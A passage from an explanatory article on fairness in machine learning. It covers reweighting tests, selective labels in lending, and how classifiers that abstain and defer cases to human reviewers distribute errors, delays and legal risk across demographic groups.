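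Pfohl and colleagues propose checking for this by reweighting the data. For a performance measure $m$, such as accuracy, they compare a group's own average with a weighted average over everyone:

$$T_a=E[m\mid A=a]-\frac{E[w_a(V)\,m]}{E[w_a(V)]},\qquad w_a(V)\propto P(A=a\mid V)$$

The weights give the whole population the group's mix of $V$, where $V$ can be the features, the label or the score. If $T_a$ is zero, the difference in $V$ explains the group's performance. In the example, giving everyone group B's mix of risks produces an accuracy of 78%, so $T_B=0$.

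In American census data, differences in features explained much of the difference in performance between racial and ethnic groups when models predicted income, but generally not when they predicted public health insurance. People with the same features had different insurance outcomes depending on their group, and adding race and ethnicity to the insurance model improved predictions for nearly all groups.

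This test can't prove that a model is good, because $T_a$ would also be zero for a crude model that ignores most of the features and performs equally badly for similar people in both groups. The test also can't detect biased labels. Pfohl and colleagues warn that a model that predicts accurately in the observed data can still be systematically wrong in reality, and that nobody can detect this from the same data without knowing how the bias arose. For example, the cost-based score would have looked fair if it had been checked only against cost.

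Forcing the two groups to have equal miss rates can harm patients if the scores are right. To lower the share of ill patients missed in group B from 53% to group A's 38%, the hospital would have to treat about 140 people with a 40% risk, of whom 84 are healthy. If treatment does more good than harm only above a 50% risk, treating these people leaves them worse off on average. Raising group A's miss rate to 53% instead would leave about 43 more of its ill patients untreated and help nobody in group B.

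American guidelines advise doctors to consider statins, which lower cholesterol, when a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years exceeds 7.5%, and stronger treatment above 20%. Using data from 25,619 people, researchers trained a risk model with a penalty for unequal error rates among Black women, white women, Black men and white men. The penalty brought the error rates closer together, but people with a predicted risk of 20% had an actual risk of about 44%. Many people who should have qualified for stronger treatment would therefore have fallen below the 20% cut-off.

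This argument applies only if the same threshold is right for everyone and the label measures what matters. The care management program used cost as a proxy for need, so treating patients with the same score the same way caused the harm.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Correct labels can still mislead if only some people have them. A bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, and a hospital that biopsies only suspicious moles doesn't learn which of the others were cancerous. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that finding no gap between groups among accepted people doesn't guarantee there is none in the whole population.

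The observed gap in equal opportunity is always zero. Suppose a bank approves 90 of 100 future repayers in one group and 50 of 100 in another. The true gap is 40 percentage points. But the bank can identify repayers only among the people it approved, so its records show a 100% approval rate for repayers in both groups. A group threshold fitted to these records would have no gap to correct.

The bank could use a model to fill in the missing outcomes, but this adds another error. Let $r_a$ be the share of group $a$ that the bank rejects, and $\epsilon_a$ the amount by which the model overestimates repayment among them. If the bank wants to know the difference $\Delta$ between two groups' repayment rates, it will instead measure

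$$\tilde\Delta=\Delta+r_1\epsilon_1-r_0\epsilon_0$$

If the bank rejects 20% of group 1 and 50% of group 0, and the model overestimates repayment by 10 percentage points in both, the measured difference between the groups is off by 3 points. This happens because the bank relies on the model more often for group 0.

Valdrighi and colleagues tested the consequences in simulations of lending, bail and school admission, but not medical care. In the lending simulation, three learning algorithms designed to be fair measured fairness only among accepted applicants. Their true gaps in approval rates among applicants who would repay averaged between 0.30 and 0.41. The researchers' own method, which estimates the missing outcomes and accepts more applicants whose outcomes are uncertain, had an average gap of 0.03 but earned the lender about a quarter less than the others.

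These estimates require that everyone the system might reject also had some chance of being accepted. A hospital could meet this condition by examining a random sample of the patients its model would normally pass over. If it examines 5% of them, each examined patient counts as 20 when the hospital estimates how many illnesses the model misses in each group. It would have to sample a larger share of small groups, since 5% of 200 patients is only ten people.

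## Sending uncertain cases to people: who is refused and who then decides

When a classifier abstains, the decision usually goes to a person. Selective accuracy leaves these decisions out, so it can rise while the people whose cases the classifier refuses end up worse off. Their outcomes depend on how often the classifier refuses and how well the reviewer decides.

### Adding the reviewer's errors

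Suppose a model answers a share $c_g$ of the cases in group $g$ and gets a share $m_g$ of them wrong, while a reviewer decides the rest with an error rate of $h_g$. The group's total error rate is

$$E_g=c_g\,m_g+(1-c_g)\,h_g$$

Say the model answers 90% of cases in group A and 60% in group B, with error rates of 5% and 10%. If it had to answer the refused cases too, it would get 30% of them wrong in both groups. With 1,000 people in each group, the total errors are:

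| Who decides the refused cases | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 45 + 30 = 75 (7.5%) | 60 + 120 = 180 (18%) |
| A reviewer who gets 15% wrong | 45 + 15 = 60 (6%) | 60 + 60 = 120 (12%) |
| A reviewer who gets 30% wrong | 45 + 30 = 75 (7.5%) | 60 + 120 = 180 (18%) |
| A reviewer who gets 15% wrong in A and 40% in B | 45 + 15 = 60 (6%) | 60 + 160 = 220 (22%) |

Selective accuracy is 95% for group A and 90% for group B whichever of the three reviewers decides the refused cases, so it can't be used to compare the reviewers. If $r_g$ is the model's error rate on the refused cases, deferring them changes the group's total error rate by $(1-c_g)(h_g-r_g)$. Deferral therefore helps group B only if the reviewer makes fewer errors on those cases than the model would. The model refuses four times as many people in B as in A, so a change in the reviewer's error rate affects B's total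 error rate four times as much. The good reviewer narrows the gap in total error rate between the groups from 10.5 to 6 percentage points, and the biased one widens it to 16.

The reviewer who gets 30% wrong prevents no errors, but people still wait for the review. If a review takes five days and the model's output is immediate, the average wait is half a day in group A and two days in group B.

An operator has to measure reviewers' error rate on the refused cases, separately for each group, because these cases may be harder than average. Researchers rarely test the whole system of classifier and reviewers. According to *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), existing medical imaging benchmarks do not evaluate fairness, deferral and reviewers' workload together.

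### Withholding a prediction or adding a warning

*Unequal Uncertainty*, by Holli Sargeant, Mackenzie Jorgensen and colleagues, compares two ways of handling uncertain predictions when a person makes the final decision. Under selective abstention, the system hides the prediction and the person decides without it. Under selective friction, the system shows every prediction but puts a yellow flag on the uncertain ones. Both measure uncertainty by the entropy of the score $p$:

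$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy of a two-label prediction, measured in bits, is 1 at a score of 0.5 and 0 at scores of 0 and 1. An entropy threshold of 0.72 sends cases with scores between about 0.2 and 0.8 to a person, so with two labels it works like a confidence threshold of 0.8.

The article applies both interventions to hypothetical models, without running an experiment. In the first case study, a model predicts whether loan applicants will repay. Applicants from groups with thin or incomplete credit histories tend to get uncertain predictions, so abstention sends them to a loan officer more often than other applicants. They wait longer, and their outcome depends more on which officer they get. Two equally creditworthy people can go through different procedures because the model had less data on one person's group.

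Friction keeps everyone in the same procedure, but the flag can encourage a lender to override the model. The main risk the article identifies is that a lender, out of prejudice or distrust of the flag, will refuse an applicant whom the model expects to repay, with some uncertainty. It cites Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) as evidence that most lenders' overrides are no better than random or favour people who are already advantaged. But that study is about judges' bail decisions, so it is more relevant to the article's second case study, in which a judge sees a prediction of whether an offender will reoffend.

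American courts already use a form of friction. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing but required written warnings about the tool's limitations. According to the article, these warnings probably do not help much, because judges have few ways to evaluate the tool and seeing a score can anchor their judgment. In both case studies, the outcome also has not happened yet, so the reviewer cannot look up the right answer.

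### Refusals under British equality law

The American rules discussed earlier restrict separate cut-offs for different groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* examines whether applying one uncertainty threshold to everyone can be unlawful in the United Kingdom.

Sending uncertain cases to people probably isn't direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. The article considers the link between uncertainty and group membership too loose for that, since uncertainty also depends on data quality and on how well the model fits. Indirect discrimination is more likely. Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule is unlawful if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The article argues that sending a group to a slower and less consistent procedure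 is already a disadvantage, even if nobody has shown that the resulting decisions are worse.

A lender could reply that abstention prevents wrong decisions, but it would need evidence that its reviewers do better than the model on the refused cases, which in the example means $h_g<r_g$. It would also have to explain why a less discriminatory measure would not be enough. The article suggests recalibration, group-specific thresholds or friction. But recalibrating a group's overconfident scores makes them less certain, so the model may refuse members of that group more often. A threshold that depends on race could itself be direct discrimination, which an employer or lender cannot defend as proportionate.

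According to the article, friction is easier to justify because the reviewer still has the information in the prediction and no one is sent through a separate procedure. This advantage disappears if the flags lead to biased overrides.

Data protection law gives companies another reason to involve a person. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most fully automated decisions but requires safeguards, such as a right to contest the decision. These safeguards don't apply if a human is meaningfully involved. A lender may therefore add a reviewer who approves nearly everything, or one who introduces new bias. Public bodies also have a duty to look for discrimination. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to check whether its facial recognition software was biased, although nobody had proved that it was.

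### How people decide after a refusal

In an earlier experiment, people were significantly more accurate when they were told that the model had deferred but were not shown its prediction. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked participants whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal. Each participant judged 80 images on which the model had deferred. For a quarter of the images they saw only that the model had deferred, for a quarter only its prediction, for a quarter both, and for the rest neither. The result contradicts an assumption behind the case for friction, that people decide better when they see an uncertain prediction.

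But the researchers had chosen the images so that the model was right on half of them, no better than chance. In the example above, the model would be right on 70% of the refused cases, so seeing its predictions might help a reviewer.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested abstention with 259 clinicians. Each clinician read nine cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat them for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which can occur together. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, one group of clinicians saw all the model's predictions. The other group saw the message that the model "defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few correct ones. The table covers only the conditions for which the system withheld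 its prediction, or would have done:

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions removed nearly all the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed ones. The clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had to confirm beforehand that it wasn't one. They may also have focused on the conditions for which they saw a prediction. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, but the experienced users were also older and more often physicians. The cases without AI always came first, so the order may have affected the results.

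The reviewer's error rate in the formula therefore depends on more than the reviewer. These clinicians' error rate was 38% when they worked without AI and 45% after a refusal. This difference was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. This system also had information about which predictions were wrong, which no hospital's system has.

The mix of refused cases can matter too. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Much of the Same* that deferral methods send on a large share of rare cases. Only 3.2% of their training chest x-rays showed a collapsed lung. When three methods each deferred 10% of all test images, they sent on between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung. If the condition was equally rare in the test images, these made up only about 12–16% of the reviewer's queue. But in a task with two types of galaxies, making one type rarer in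 the training data raised its share of the deferred images from about half to about 90% with two of the methods.

The researchers then asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxy images each as smooth or not, without telling them whether their answers were right. People recognized 72% of the smooth galaxies when half of the images were smooth, 62% when nine in ten were, and 79% when one in ten was. Accuracy on the other galaxies was also lower when they were more common. One explanation is that people expected a more even mix and started to doubt a long run of identical answers. In both uneven conditions, when people switched to the other answer, they were less likely to be correct after a longer run. The participants were lay people, and doctors who know how common a condition is may react differently. Telling reviewers the likely mix is an easy precaution.

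Equalizing a statistical measure across groups can also make people's decisions less equal. A conformal predictor gives a set of possible labels, with more labels when it is less certain. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) showed such sets to participants. Adjusting the sets to contain the right answer equally often in every group increased the differences between groups in people's decisions. Making the sets equally large across groups reduced those differences. If one group is harder to predict, its sets have to be larger to contain the right answer as often, so the person has more options to choose from.

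### Equal refusal rates with unequal errors

Refusal rates sometimes differ little between groups. In *Knowing When to Defer*, Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) studied three models that predict whether a student will answer the next mathematics question correctly. Like Jones and colleagues, they used Monte Carlo dropout and refused the 20% of predictions that varied most between runs. This raised accuracy from about 72% to 75%. Refusal rates were 19–22% for female students, male students and those of unspecified gender. They differed more by age, at 15–18% in school years 5–8 and 22–29% in years 9–11, probably because older students get harder questions.

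The even refusal rates for girls and boys don't show that the models serve both equally well, and the study doesn't report error rates by gender. A model could refuse 200 of 1,000 cases in each of two groups, then make 40 errors among the 800 it answers in one group and 160 in the other. The refusal rate depends on how many predictions are uncertain, not on how many of the confident ones are wrong. An offset in one group's logits can therefore create confident errors without changing the refusal rate, if it moves as many cases out of the uncertain range as into it.

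The models refused to make a prediction least often for the weakest quarter of students, at a rate of 16–17%. Mitton and colleagues see this as a sign of fairness, since the models don't simply pass weak students to a teacher. But the models can often predict with confidence that a student will fail a hard question. A weak student who would have answered correctly may then get a confident wrong prediction that no teacher reviews.

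If thresholds were set by age so that the models refused 20% of cases in every age group, the models would answer more of the doubtful cases among older students and refuse more of the clearer ones among younger students. Whether refusing helps either group depends on how accurately teachers judge the refused cases. By the study's figures, the models would have been wrong on about 38% of the refused predictions, and nobody has tested whether teachers in a classroom would be wrong less often.

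### Training with the reviewer in view

Ordinary abstention ignores how good the reviewer is. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed learning to defer, which minimizes the loss of the model and the reviewer together:

$$\sum_i\left[(1-s_i)\,\ell(y_i,\hat y_i)+s_i\,\ell(y_i,d_i)\right]$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the model's prediction, $d_i$ the reviewer's decision and $y_i$ the correct label. The system defers case $i$ if $s_i=1$ and answers it if $s_i=0$. Ordinary abstention replaces the reviewer's loss with a constant, as in Chow's rule. Madras and colleagues prove that learning to defer is equivalent to ordinary abstention if the reviewer has the same loss on every case. Otherwise, learning to defer can let the model answer an uncertain case when the reviewer would do worse. For example, a model that is poor at recognizing melanomas without pigment should still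 answer if the doctor is worse at recognizing them.

With the biased reviewer from the first example, the system would defer group A's uncertain cases and answer group B's itself. Total errors would fall from 280 to 240, and group B's error rate would fall from 22% to 18%. But 18% is no better than group B would get without a reviewer, so only group A would benefit from human review. The gap between the groups' error rates would be 12 points, wider than the 10.5 points without a reviewer. Madras and colleagues therefore offer an optional penalty for differences in false positive and false negative rates between groups.

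The tests used COMPAS data and health insurance records, with simulated reviewers. One test made the reviewer unreliable by reversing 30% of its decisions about younger defendants. The system learned to defer fewer cases involving younger defendants and more involving older ones. The best combinations of model and reviewer were more accurate than either alone, and accuracy in the worst-served subgroup also improved. But the simulated reviewer on COMPAS knew which defendants would go on to commit a violent crime, which is part of the outcome being predicted and something a real judge cannot know.

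A simple version fits two thresholds to a finished model's scores and defers the cases that fall between them. An operator can choose a different pair for each group. But thresholds on the score alone can't account for a reviewer who is unreliable with younger people, so this test required a version that also used the defendants' features. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) presents a newer method for adding deferral to a trained model. The method has no fairness constraint, and the paper warns that a lender's pattern of deferrals could reveal demographic information about applicants.

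All these methods need records of reviewers' decisions on cases with known outcomes. They also assume that reviewers will keep deciding the same way once the system changes which cases they see and what information they get with them. The experiments with clinicians and galaxy images cast doubt on that assumption.

### Refusing only when the data rule out both answers

As mentioned earlier, *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* proposes abstaining only when a statistical test rules out both answers. Its method, by Owen O'Neill and Fintan Costello, puts people with identical recorded features into one group and requires the same answer for all of them. For a group of $N$ people, $T$ of them positive, it asks how many positives another $N$ people of the same kind might contain. If every rate of positives was equally plausible beforehand, the probability of finding none is

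$$P(0)=\prod_{j=0}^{T}\frac{N-T+1+j}{2N-T+1+j}$$

If this value is extremely small, the method rules out answering "no" for the whole group. A similar calculation can rule out "yes". In a group of six people with three positives, both answers remain possible, so the method uses broader groups instead. In a group of 100 with 51 positives, it rules out both and abstains.

The method can also abstain where one answer is clearly better. For example, one group might have 20 people with 6 positives, and another 100 people with 30. By the formula, the chance of finding no positives is about 0.5% for the first group and about 4 in 100 billion for the second. With the cut-off used for the Adult census data, the method answers for the first group and abstains for the second, although 30% are positive in both. Answering "no" for the 100 people would be right 70% of the time. Abstaining on them reduces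 errors only if the reviewer gets fewer than 30% wrong, and the method doesn't take the reviewer's error rate into account.

The method abstained on 9.6% of people in the COMPAS data, 11.3% in the bank marketing data and 50.4% in Adult. It was 94.2% accurate on the Adult cases it answered, but an ordinary decision tree reached 93.5% on the same people, so most of this accuracy came from leaving out the harder half. Its lead was larger on COMPAS, where it was 77.6% accurate and the best alternative was 68.7% accurate. But the COMPAS groups have fewer than four members on average, and the researchers measured accuracy on the same people whose labels the method had used, so part of the lead may come from fitting those labels.

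With the cut-off used for the Adult dataset, only people in groups of roughly 40 or more can be refused an answer. In that dataset, 37% of non-white people belong to groups of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of white people. People in these small groups always get an answer, however little data there is on people like them. O'Neill and Costello leave testing the method on new people for future work, so it is unknown how accurate these answers would be in use.
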